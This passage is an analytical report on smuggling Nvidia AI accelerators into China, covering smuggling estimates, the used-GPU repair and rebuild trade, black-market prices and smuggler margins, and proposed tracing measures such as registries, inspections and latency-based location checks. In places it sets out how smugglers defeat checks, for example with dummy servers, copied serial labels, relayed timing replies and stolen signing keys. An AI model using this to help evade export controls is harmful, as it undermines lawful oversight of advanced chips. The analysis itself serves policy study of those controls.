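| Both years | H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 452 (194–1,300) | 663 (294–1,593) |

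The three estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is only limited evidence that they are right. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers in 2024 largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical Chinese dealer sells, the error affects all three estimates. Only Epoch AI's diversion model has a different starting point.

The estimates differ more on computing power than on the number of chips because they are based on different mixes of chip models. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83 percent of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes 67 percent. Both treat the rest as A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes roughly equal numbers of Hopper and Blackwell chips, and ChinaTalk assumes fewer Blackwells.

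### How many of the smuggled chips could be used?

Neither Epoch AI nor the earlier estimates separate new chips from used ones, but their data allow some rough limits.

In four of the smuggling cases on Epoch AI's list, the chips appear to have been new. Supermicro and Lenovo sold servers they had built, and Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and one of its server partners. In the fourth case, a Chinese broker who calls himself William arranged an order of 2,400 H100s, large enough that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation, which they would be unlikely to do for used chips. These cases account for about 134,000 of the 157,000 chips on the list, or 85 percent. At most 15 percent of the chips in known cases could therefore be second-hand, and the true share is probably far lower because nearly all the remaining chips are H100s from around 2024.

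The number of A100s offers another way to estimate the share of used hardware, since the A100 was the only controlled Nvidia accelerator old enough for companies to be retiring it in large numbers in 2024. Epoch AI's list includes 466 A100s, or 0.3 percent of the chips listed. The Janford group sent 400, a Shenzhen merchant sold 60 and a college student carried 6.

The assumed mix of chip models gives a much higher number, nearly 29,000 A100s, or 17 percent of the 169,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's own totals suggest fewer. The 169,000 chips supply 159,000 H100-equivalents, an average of 0.94 each. Since an A100 counts as 0.315 of an H100, that average fits a mix with about 9 percent A100s. The difference may come from how the model handles uncertainty, as middle estimates of two quantities don't have to match exactly.

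| Basis for 2024 | A100 share | Number of A100s | Share of smuggled computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's middle totals | 9 percent | 15,000 | 3 percent |
| Epoch AI's stated mix | 17 percent | 29,000 | 6 percent |
| CNAS's mix and total | 33 percent | 45,000 | 14 percent |

These estimates count A100s, many of which were probably new, since Nvidia sold the model for years and distributors could still have had some in stock. The estimates also exclude any used H100s, perhaps from startups that had run out of money, though there can't have been many in 2024. The A100 count is therefore a reasonable, though not strict, upper limit on what used chips could have contributed that year.

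Used chips probably made up an even smaller share in 2025. Blackwell chips had only just come on the market, so nearly all the smuggled ones must have been new, and the assumed mix allows for few A100s. If all 29,000 A100s from 2024 were used and only a few more used chips were smuggled in 2025, used chips would make up about 6 percent of the chips smuggled over the two years and between 1 and 2 percent of the computing power.

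Counting 8-bit operations undervalues the A100, whose 80-gigabyte version has 61 percent of an H100's memory bandwidth. But even if each A100 counted as 0.61 of an H100, 29,000 A100s would equal fewer than 18,000 H100s.

### Would anyone notice used chips?

All these limits may miss used sales, because reporters and prosecutors learn about smuggling from large orders, company records and suspicious customers, and a used sale may involve none of these.

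A buyer ordering 750 new servers has to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff, as the three men posing as suppliers to Thailand had to. A marketplace seller of 16 used A100s may never have read an export rule. If the seller ships to a US address, there may be no export document until a later owner sends the cards abroad. Investigators can ask Supermicro where its servers went, but they can't ask thousands of small dealers the same thing.

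Epoch AI's figures fit this objection fairly well. Its list contains about a third as many chips as its estimate of the total for both years, but the list's 466 A100s are only about a sixtieth of the 29,000 that Epoch's stated mix of chips implies for 2024, or a thirtieth with the lower figure. Older chips may therefore escape notice much more often than new ones.

The gap may have other causes. The 17 percent is an assumption, and the true share may be much smaller. Many of the A100s on sale in China may have arrived lawfully before October 2022. Some reports describe dozens of Chinese sellers but don't include the number of chips sold of each model, so any A100s among those sales are missing from the list. The gap is a reason for caution about the number of used chips, but it can't show that a large hidden trade exists.

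Even a large hidden trade in A100s would make little difference to the total computing power. If smugglers had moved 100,000 used A100s undetected, more than ten times as many as Core 4 was offering in its eBay cluster, they would have added about 31,500 H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate. Matching the 141,000 H100-equivalents in the Supermicro allegations alone would take nearly 450,000 A100s, so smugglers would have had to buy about 47 clusters the size of Core 4's without anyone in the industry noticing.

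Smugglers also had financial reasons to prefer new chips. False papers and freight cost about the same for a server full of A100s as for one full of H100s, but the H100s were much more profitable. Leslie Zhou, a broker in Epoch AI's list, sold about 2,000 H100s for $103 million that had cost roughly $50 million, a markup of about $212,000 for every eight chips. Another broker, known as Mike, made about $83,000 for every eight. A smuggler who paid Core 4's asking price of $50,000 for eight A100s and sold them at the highest Chinese price reported in June 2026, $82,000, would make $32,000 before expenses.

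New servers therefore almost certainly supplied most of the smuggled computing power in 2024 and 2025, and very probably most of the chips. The number of smuggled used chips could still be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. A few hundred may be enough for a buyer that needs only a small cluster, such as a military laboratory.

Used hardware could make up a larger share of smuggling after 2025, when Epoch AI's estimate ends. A markup of $32,000 on a $50,000 server is 64 percent, compared with the 28 percent that Mike made on new H100s, so a smuggler with little money may now do better with used hardware. Stricter checks on new servers also make used ones relatively easier to get. And companies have begun to sell used H100s, each of which adds as much computing power as a new one. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, smuggling 10,000 used H100s would add as much computing power as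 smuggling more than 31,000 A100s.

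## Repair, rebuilding and resale inside China

Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia accelerators are already in use in China. Nvidia can't legally service the restricted models there, and replacements are expensive, so Chinese owners and dealers repair, rebuild and resell existing accelerators.

### Where the chips came from

China's used accelerators are a mix of A100s imported before the export controls, the weaker versions that Nvidia sold there afterwards, and smuggled A100s and H100s. An A100 imported lawfully in 2021 looks the same to a buyer in Shenzhen as one smuggled through Malaysia in 2024. Nvidia's software shows each chip's model and serial number, but not how it entered the country.

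The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that a state-owned institute under China's industry ministry awarded a contract for a system with four A100s. The supplier belongs to the state-linked group Tsinghua Unigroup and was not an authorized Nvidia distributor in June 2026. As is typical, the origin of the chips is unclear. The supplier could have bought them from a smuggler or from a Chinese company that imported them before the export controls.

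Only the smuggled chips would have added to China's stock since 2022. That stock changes as follows:

working chips at year's end = working chips at the start + new arrivals + repaired chips − failures − chips sent abroad

Resale within China doesn't change the total number of chips there, but it can make them more useful. A startup with no customers may leave its A100s idle, while a company that has just bought them will probably run them day and night. Some chips also leave China. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, mentions a Shenzhen dealer who says he also sells Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians.

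### The repair trade

Around a dozen small companies were repairing Nvidia's AI chips by mid-2025, two of them told Reuters (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Both are in Shenzhen and mostly fix H100s. One had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It was soon repairing up to 500 a month, and had a room for 256 servers where it could test them under the conditions of a customer's data center. The other had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them, and could handle up to 200 a month.

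One repair company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair. Another charged about 10 percent of the chip's original price, or about $3,000 for an H100 that cost $30,000. The work includes testing software, finding faults in the board or memory, and replacing broken parts.

Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* lists more faults, though some of them are the writer's inference. Thermal paste dries out, connector pins bend or corrode, and solder joints crack under the processor. A good workshop can fix all of these, but not a cracked processor or one that has come away from the layer connecting it to its memory. Reuters also mentions fan repairs, which Tom's Hardware takes as a sign that the shops work on plug-in A100s and H100s. Those cards have no fans, so the shops probably meant fans in servers or on gaming cards.

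Reuters treats the growth of the repair trade as evidence of extensive smuggling. That inference is reasonable for H100s, which Nvidia never sold in China before the controls, but much less convincing for A100s. Many lawfully sold A100s were four or five years old by 2025, so Nvidia's usual three-year warranty would have run out even without the controls.

The repair figures allow a rough check on the smuggling estimates. At full capacity the two shops would fix 8,400 chips a year, including at least 4,200 H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that smugglers brought in about 140,000 H100s and H200s in 2024. If those made up the whole stock, the two shops alone would repair 3 percent of it each year, compared with the 0.82 percent of H100s that the American supercomputing center replaced. Either H100s break more often in China, or the stock was larger, or the shops described their best months. The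 third seems likely, since both shops gave their figures as "up to" a number.

The failure rate also determines how much repair adds to the stock. The table shows this for a starting stock of 100,000 chips, assuming that shops can fix four out of five failures.

| Share failing each year | Working after five years without repair | Working after five years with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95,100 | 99,000 |
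| 3 percent | 85,900 | 97,000 |
| 20 percent | 32,800 | 81,500 |

Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which implies a failure rate of at least 20 percent a year. That is far higher than the rates measured at the supercomputing center or in DumpsterCluster. People who repair chips see mostly broken ones, so they may overestimate how often chips break, but Chinese owners may also run their chips hotter and maintain them less carefully. At an annual failure rate of 3 percent, repair would preserve about 11,000 of every 100,000 chips over five years, which is useful but much less than China would gain from a single large smuggling operation.

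### Moving a processor to another board

When a board fails, the processor on it often still works. A grid of tiny solder balls connects the two. To move the processor, a technician heats the board until the solder melts, lifts the chip off and cleans away the old solder. The technician then attaches new balls, a step called reballing, and melts them onto another board. A shop may be able to make one working card from two dead ones if one has a bad board and the other has a bad processor.

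The YouTube channel Gamers Nexus visited repair shops in China for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). One technician called desoldering and reballing "the easy part". The shops salvaged processors from the dead boards of export-controlled GPUs and built cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions.

Adding memory is much easier on a gaming card than on an accelerator. An A100's memory stacks share a package with the processor, so a repair shop can't simply solder on more. A gaming card's memory chips sit separately on the board. Nvidia's RTX 4090 board has memory on only one side, giving 24 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB* describes a Chinese kit with a board that takes chips on both sides, for a total of 48 gigabytes. The kit's $142 price doesn't include the original card or the extra memory. HotHardware's *Wild GeForce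 RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB* explains that the new board also needs altered firmware, and that the Russian technician who demonstrated the upgrade bought a board with the firmware already installed.

A single RTX 4090 rebuilt with 48 gigabytes of memory can hold a 70-billion-parameter model that needs 42 gigabytes. Its memory bandwidth stays at about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most 29 tokens a second for one user, half the maximum for an 80-gigabyte A100.

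Factories do similar work in bulk. After the United States restricted the RTX 4090 in 2023, AleksandarK reported in *Special Chinese Factories are Dismantling NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards* that Chinese factories were moving the card's processor and memory to boards suited to servers. They also replaced the three- or four-slot cooler with a two-slot one so that more cards fit in a server. Leftover coolers and empty boards then appeared on the Chinese market at very low prices.

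By 2026 the trade had spread to cheaper cards. TweakTown found RTX 4080s with 32 gigabytes of memory, twice the normal amount, in China's second-hand market, and thought they looked more like factory products than one-off repairs. A similar version of the RTX 4080 Super had sold for about 9,200 yuan ($1,300) the year before. The RTX 4080's TPP of about 3,100 is low enough to qualify for the gaming exemption from the main chip controls. Rebuilders can therefore get these cards without smuggling, and each conversion adds to the hardware available for AI.

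None of these rebuilt models could have mined Ethereum, because the RTX 4090 and 4080 both went on sale after the Merge. The best-documented mining card with expanded memory is the CMP 170HX, whose owners unlocked memory that was already on the card. Chinese rebuilders may also use RTX 30 cards from former mines, but buyers can learn even less about the past of a rebuilt card than about that of an ordinary used one.

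Rebuilding can also disguise smuggled processors, which look like local salvage once they are on Chinese-made boards. Gamers Nexus interviewed a Chinese citizen in the United States who bought graphics cards there, stripped them and sent the processors to companies in China, in violation of US export law. In Arizona, a viewer of the channel met a smuggler who carried a GPU testing rig in a car. The smuggler was probably buying used cards, since sealed new ones would hardly need testing.

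### Old accelerators instead of the H20

In August 2025, after Beijing had discouraged companies from buying the H20, the Taiwanese technology newspaper DigiTimes reported that demand had surged for used A100s and H100s, which Chinese firms were stripping and rebuilding into cheap systems for running models. The Tom's Hardware summary of the report, *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, does not give a number.

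Tom's Hardware argues that even a reused A100 is a better choice than a new H20 because the H20 has so little computing power. The A100 is better for processing long prompts, which it does about twice as fast. But the H20 should generate text faster, because its memory bandwidth is around 4,000 gigabytes a second, twice that of the 80-gigabyte A100.

Price better explains the surge in demand. Reuters' sources expected a server with eight H20s to cost more than 1 million yuan in July 2025. Late that year, a server with A100s cost about 200,000 yuan. Even if the H20 server generated text twice as fast, it cost about five times as much.

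### Why A100 prices tripled

By June 2026, A100 servers cost as much as 600,000 yuan. James, summarizing a Financial Times report based on interviews with chip traders, attributes the increase to tighter US enforcement and to Chinese customs officers blocking the H200. The article converts this to $82,000, but at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, it is nearly $90,000.

Prices for new servers rose even more. Reuters reported in April that a server with eight B300s cost about 7 million yuan in China, compared with $550,000 in the United States, according to *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (The Next Web, 2026). *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, followed the price through to October. At the end of November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million. A week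 later, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) gave a price of $3 million, citing the South China Morning Post.

| Date | A100 server (yuan) | B300 server (yuan) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 200,000 | 4 million | James |
| April 2026 | not reported | 5.5–7 million | 财经杂志 |
| June 2026 | up to 600,000 | over 8 million | James |
| September 2026 | not reported | over 15 million | 财经杂志 |
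| 10 October 2026 | not reported | 17 million or more | 财经杂志 |
| Late November to early December 2026 | not reported | 20–23 million | 方, Ferreira |

Price increases like these could come from enforcement cutting supply or from growing demand, and prices alone don't show which. The number of sales would help, because it falls when supply is cut and may rise when demand grows, but nobody publishes it.

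Demand grew both inside and outside China. 快科技's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026) cites a report by the investment firm a16z that H200 rents rose 143 percent between January and October. SemiAnalysis heard of customers subletting parts of their rented clusters. In China, traders began selling A100 rentals for future dates at fixed prices, according to 东方财富网's *A100系列首现租赁期货 算力租赁交易形态再进化* (2026). Customers probably would not book a six-year-old design in advance if they expected to find something better.

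But worldwide demand doesn't explain why A100 servers tripled in price in China. Nvidia said that A100 rents across the market rose by nearly 15 percent between January and May. Purchase prices can rise more than rents, but hardly by that much more, so something specific to China must account for most of the difference.

Traders attribute the high prices to scarcity. Several told the Financial Times that supplies had shrunk since US investigations intensified, and that Taiwan and Malaysia had tightened their checks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate scarcity, but rents also suggest that supply has tightened. In 2024, GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* reported that Chinese data centers charged $6 an hour for eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States. James reports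 that by June 2026, Chinese GPU rents matched or exceeded American ones.

The clearest evidence came in November, when the new US rule on remote access took effect. 方 reports that B300 rents inside China rose by nearly 10 percent after mid-November, while American rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. Growing demand for AI would have raised both, so the split suggests that the rule kept Chinese customers out of foreign data centers and left more capacity for everyone else. Part of the American decline may have come before the rule, though.

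The controls were therefore very probably restricting supply by late 2026. The separate effects of U.S. and Chinese policy on the earlier A100 price increase are harder to estimate, because both governments cut off alternatives in the same months. The price could rise even without a drop in the number of A100s, because buyers who couldn't get newer chips began competing for old ones. If the number on sale stayed the same and buyers cut their purchases by about 0.5 percent for each 1 percent increase in price, a tripling of the price would mean that demand at the old price had grown by about 70 percent.

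Higher chip prices also make repairs more worthwhile. In late 2025 an A100 cost 25,000 yuan, including its share of the server's cost, so a difficult repair at 20,000 yuan made little sense. When an A100 costs 75,000 yuan, the same repair saves the owner a lot of money. Some of the A100s that returned to service in 2026 had probably sat unused for months.

### What a smuggler could earn

The gap between Chinese and American prices depends on which version of the A100 is in the server, which the Financial Times figures don't specify. Core 4 asked about $50,000 for a server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s, about $40,000 less than the highest Chinese price. It asked about $87,000 for the 80-gigabyte version, only about $3,000 less than that price. At Standard Mobile Company's prices, eight A100s cost between $22,400 and $36,000, but a smuggler would still need a server.

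Smuggling A100s into China was not profitable in late 2025. A price of 200,000 yuan was then about $28,000, far below what Core 4 later asked. Even if a smuggler had bought GPUs at the low end of Standard Mobile Company's range, less than $6,000 would have been left for the server, freight and all other expenses. Most A100s on sale in China at that time had therefore probably been in the country for a while.

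The gap must also cover costs that 财经杂志 describes. Ordinary imports from Hong Kong are subject to a 13 percent value-added tax, and a sale of AMD servers nearly failed because the seller would pay only 10 of the 13 percentage points. After the two sides agreed on a price, the brokers couldn't transfer the buyer's money to Hong Kong. A trading company took over the payment, customs and shipping for a cut, and one of the brokers got nothing. Another broker hoped to earn $5,000 per B300 server.

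The table shows an estimate of what is left for one server, assuming the Chinese price includes the tax, the broker's fee is the same for both servers, and freight and handling cost $3,000.

| Item | Eight A100s (40 GB) | Eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Price in China | $90,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Tax | $10,000 | $345,000 |
| Broker | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Purchase in the United States | $50,000 | $550,000 |
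| Freight and handling | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Left over | $22,000 | $2,097,000 |

Customs officers may seize a server on the way. A smuggler breaks even when

share of servers lost = 1 − (purchase + freight) ÷ (Chinese price − tax − broker's fee)

With these figures, a smuggler could lose 29 percent of A100 shipments, or 79 percent of B300 shipments, and still break even. Neither percentage accounts for the risk of prison. The A100 price dates from June and may have risen since, but the incentive to smuggle new B300s is now clearly much stronger.

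Few people earn these margins. When one broker went to a Shenzhen hotel where the owner of some B300s was supposedly staying, 40 or 50 people were waiting outside, and every one he asked was another broker. They had come from businesses including restaurants, gold dealing and Bitcoin mining. In another case, a middleman disappeared with more than 8 million yuan that a buyer had paid for memory chips.

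Sellers also break contracts when prices rise. If a seller agrees to deliver a B300 server for 7 million yuan and the price reaches 13 million before delivery, the seller can pay a 30 percent penalty, sell to someone else and still earn 3.9 million yuan more. The same broker told 财经杂志 that the B300s available for immediate sale came from such broken contracts. An advertised B300 is therefore a resold server that has probably never run a customer's job.

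Outside China, the November rule has put more B300s up for resale. Sellers have offered deals for thousands of them since it took effect, according to the president of the marketplace GPU Mart, cited by Stan. Two other people said the chips were meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. American buyers may take many of them, but a Chinese buyer willing to pay $3 million a server can outbid almost anyone. A dealer selling B300s therefore has more reason to check the buyer than one selling old A100s.

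## Tracing a GPU after its first sale

A dealer who checks a buyer learns where a GPU is supposed to go next, but no company or government agency has all the records needed to find out where it actually went.

### The records a GPU leaves

The serial numbers on an accelerator's label and in its memory identify the board fairly well, but not the processor, which a repair shop can move to another board. Anyone can also print a false label.

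The H100 has a better form of identification than a serial number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes secret keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. In a process called attestation, a verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key, and the verifier checks the signature against a certificate from Nvidia. A fake with a copied label can't pass this test, but neither attestation nor a serial number shows who owns a GPU. Nvidia introduced attestation as a standard feature with the H100, so buyers of A100s rely mainly on serial numbers.

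Nvidia's sales records show who first bought a GPU, but often not who first used it. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and distributors. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow, but these supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia may therefore have to ask two or three companies to find out who ended up with a particular chip. A warranty claim adds a date and a customer's name, but the owner of a smuggled GPU is unlikely to file one.

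IT asset disposition (ITAD) firms give former owners a certificate that usually lists the equipment by serial number and confirms that the firm wiped or destroyed the disks. Many are certified to R2 or e-Stewards, the two main standards for electronics recyclers. Auditors check that a certified firm tracks what it receives and sends hazardous scrap to suitable processors, but they do not certify individual GPUs. A GPU that has passed its tests is an ordinary product, and the firm normally stops tracking it once it is sold.

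An online marketplace has a record of the seller's account, the buyer's payment details and the delivery address, but rarely of the GPU's serial number. Since 2023, US law has required marketplaces to verify the identity of large sellers, but only if they sell new or unused consumer products.

American exporters file shipment details with the government before the goods leave. A filing lists the buyer, destination, quantity, value and export-control code, but has no space for a GPU's serial number. BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can see the filings, but the public can't. Exporters usually don't have to file for goods worth $2,500 or less unless the sale needs a license, so an exporter could ship a single 40-gigabyte A100 bought for $1,900 to many countries without filing.

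The filings total what a customer has received but don't show how much of it the customer still has. Exporters also only have to keep records for five years, so a company that shipped A100s abroad in early 2021 may already have destroyed its records of the shipment.

Customs codes are even less useful for tracing individual chips. Ansari cites research that uses customs data, including code 8542 for integrated circuits, to look for suspicious trade routes. But accelerators usually cross borders on boards or inside servers, under codes 8473 (computer parts) and 8471 (computers). Those codes also cover laptops and office machines, and don't separate used goods from new. A jump in Malaysian server exports to Hong Kong might justify an investigation, but it wouldn't show whether the servers contained A100s.

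An A100 doesn't need to contact Nvidia to run. The owner can download a driver, copy it to a computer with no internet connection and use the GPU for years. Nvidia receives data only if the owner installs its monitoring software or uses a product that has to contact the company.

### One A100 and its three owners

Consider an imaginary A100 that stays in the same eight-GPU server throughout.

| Date | Event | Who has a record | What they can't see |
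|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nvidia sells the A100 to a server maker, and a reseller delivers the server to a cloud company in Virginia | Each company, for its own sale | Nvidia may not know the Virginia company's name |
| May 2026 | The cloud company sells the server to an ITAD firm in Ohio | Both companies, probably by serial number | Neither knows the next user |
| June 2026 | An animation studio in Denver buys it on eBay | The ITAD firm, the studio and eBay | eBay has no serial number |
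| September 2026 | The studio sells it to a company in Kuala Lumpur | The studio, the buyer and the US government | The government has no GPU serial numbers |
| November 2026 | The Malaysian company moves it to another building | The Malaysian company | Nobody else knows about the move |

Nvidia may lose track of an A100 GPU in 2021, before anyone has used it. The US government first learns of the GPU in 2026, as part of a server going to Malaysia. By November, only the owner knows where it is. If the owner then sends it to Shenzhen, the latest official record will still list an address in Kuala Lumpur.

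An investigator who found this A100 in Shenzhen could probably reconstruct most of its history. Nvidia would identify the server maker, and the investigator could follow the invoices to Virginia, Ohio, Denver and Kuala Lumpur, perhaps with a court order for each American company. But these records are little help in finding the A100 in the first place.

### A registry of owners

A central registry would connect the separate records. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that sellers of high-end AI chips apply for licenses that identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could skip the license if they notified the authorities of every resale or relocation. The registry would then show every sale in the example and the November move.

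A registry can include A100s and H100s already sold, since it needs only serial numbers and cooperative owners. Identifying the owners is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent.

The government could therefore begin with large companies and cover most chips fairly quickly. The estimate for China includes about 1.1 million of the 4.5 million untraced chips. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, probably including many second-hand buyers. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), new chips are much easier to track than those already sold because only a few factories make them. Smuggled chips may never have had the paperwork needed to add them later.

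The registry's records would also become less complete with each resale. If owners reported 90 percent of resales, only 73 percent of chips would have a complete history after three resales. A smuggler could also report a sale to a front company, and the registry would still appear up to date. The registry's cost would depend mainly on how many small sales it covered and how many of them officials checked.

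Hendrycks and colleagues would also require verified decommissioning for chips that owners declare broken or obsolete. Without it, an owner could report 100 A100s as scrap and then sell them. Verification would work for any existing GPU, as long as an inspector saw the processor itself destroyed and not just the board.

Verified decommissioning of a dead GPU costs little beyond the inspector's time. Decommissioning a working A100 also means losing its resale value, perhaps $2,500 or more, so an owner who has to choose would normally sell the GPU and report the sale. The requirement would expose false claims of scrapping, but it would not detect GPUs that their owners never registered.

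### Inspections in person and by video

During an on-site inspection, BIS or an outside auditor compares serial numbers in the data center with the official list. This works for every A100 and H100, but only if the inspector has a list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that US record-keeping rules don't generally require inventory logs. Data centers in a special BIS approval program must keep them, and must also report twice a year.

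The 2026 Supermicro indictment alleges that conspirators used dummy servers and copied serial-number labels to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment runs, looking for altered labels and verifying the identity of the staff who show inspectors around. Inspectors could also have a sample of H100s sign a challenge, which dummy servers couldn't do.

The cost of an inspection matters much more for small second-hand buyers than for large data centers. Suppose a visit by two inspectors costs $15,000. That is less than 0.04 percent of the value of 2,000 used H100s at $20,000 each, but 30 percent of the $50,000 price of a server with eight A100s. Even if BIS's budget rose to the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for 2027, it couldn't visit every small buyer and would have to choose sites by risk.

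Video inspections are cheaper. Avellar and Grunewald describe fixed cameras that film the racks continuously, and video calls in which an employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular server or hold up a code, to make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video.

A video call would suit the owner of a few second-hand servers because it takes only a phone and some time. Fixed cameras would be a large expense for that owner but a small one for a big data center. Both methods work with old GPUs. However, video can't show whether the processor under a heat sink is genuine, and a successful call is little evidence of where the GPUs will be a month later.

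Inspectors can also miss a site that nobody has told them about. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors focused on Iraq's declared facilities and failed to detect its secret weapons program. Small numbers of used GPUs can be missed in a similar way, because a few servers can run in an ordinary office building.

### Asking owners to send back a GPU

Avellar and Grunewald suggest another way to check whether an owner still has a GPU. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owner to send those GPUs to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Officials would check each one and return it. An owner who failed to deliver a GPU would be investigated.

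A few requests can reveal a large diversion. If a share f of an owner's GPUs is missing, the probability that n random requests include at least one missing GPU is approximately

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If an owner has diverted 1,000 of 10,000 GPUs, there is a 90 percent chance that 22 requests to produce specific GPUs will include at least one of the missing ones.

But the deadline may not be short enough. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler could bring back a single requested A100 in a suitcase and hand it to a local courier the next day. Each trip risks a customs search and interrupts the GPU's work, so frequent requests are hard to evade this way. Officials would also have to watch for replicas and swapped serial numbers.

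This method works for A100s and H100s once a registry lists them. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centers already replace broken GPUs, and they suggest that BIS lend owners a substitute GPU.

That seems right for a large data center with spare parts and trained technicians, but less fair to a laboratory with one old server. Removing an SXM module can damage its connector, and a model that uses all eight GPUs can't run while one is at the embassy. The government would also need secure storage and trained staff at each office, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

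### Measuring distance by response time

A location check can avoid travel altogether by timing how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, then

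distance from the landmark ≤ 100 × t kilometers

For example, if the signals travel through ordinary fiber, a reply that reaches Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds of the request came from a chip no more than 400 kilometers away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster through air, which raises the absolute limit to 150 kilometers per millisecond, but the 4-millisecond reply still could not have come from Shenzhen.

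A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a badly connected server nearby. Owners can also delay replies deliberately, so the check works best when they have to show that a chip is close to a landmark.

Suppose chips that haven't left their site reply in 2 to 12 milliseconds, and the verifier accepts any reply within 12. A smuggler could move the chips up to 1,000 kilometers and forward messages to them over a fast private line, because the 10 milliseconds of slack would hide the extra travel time. That isn't far enough to reach China from Kuala Lumpur. But Hanoi is only about 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a verifier checking chips there could allow no more than 1.5 milliseconds of slack.

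*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the timing slack by putting a 5G radio inside the GPU's package. In simulations, nearly all honest replies arrived within 2.6 milliseconds of the fastest one, and the system rejected every reply forwarded over 300 kilometers of fiber. The system would need a private 5G cell at each data center and new chips, so it can't help trace used A100s or H100s.

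The basic method doesn't need new hardware in an H100. Researchers have already made a simple version work, although the owner would have to install the necessary software. An A100 lacks the H100's standard attestation feature. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest adding a second processor alongside existing chips to do the signing. On an A100, this processor would need a tamper-proof connection to the GPU. Otherwise, the owner could leave the processor in Kuala Lumpur and ship the GPU to Shenzhen.

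Scher and Thiergart consider the theft of a chip's private key to be the main security problem. Anyone with a copy of the key could sign replies in Kuala Lumpur while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A smuggler who took control of a landmark could also falsify the timings.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Ansari estimates less than $1 million for setup and several years of maintenance. Both cite the same study by Brass and Aarne, so probably either one of them misread it or they are counting different costs. Even $12.5 million is about 0.01 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in one recent quarter.

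A used GPU can't respond to the verifier while it is on a dealer's shelf or in a shipping container, which is when someone is most likely to divert it. More spending won't easily fix this. If the GPU never responds again, it may have been diverted, for example to Shenzhen, or it may be broken. The verifier would need a resale notice or a decommissioning record to know which unresponsive GPUs to investigate.

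### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress is considering making some of these checks compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to use techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law and help show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

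The wording covers later sales abroad as well as the first one, so it could apply to used GPUs. If the final definition follows the US control list, it will include A100s. A chip that can't report its location could still comply, because the Commerce Department may choose periodic inspections or inventories instead. But the requirement would not cover sales within the United States, and it might never apply to an A100 that stays with its foreign owner.

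Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections could be predictable, which would give owners time to move evidence. The concern is reasonable, but the Commerce Department could still make the visits random.

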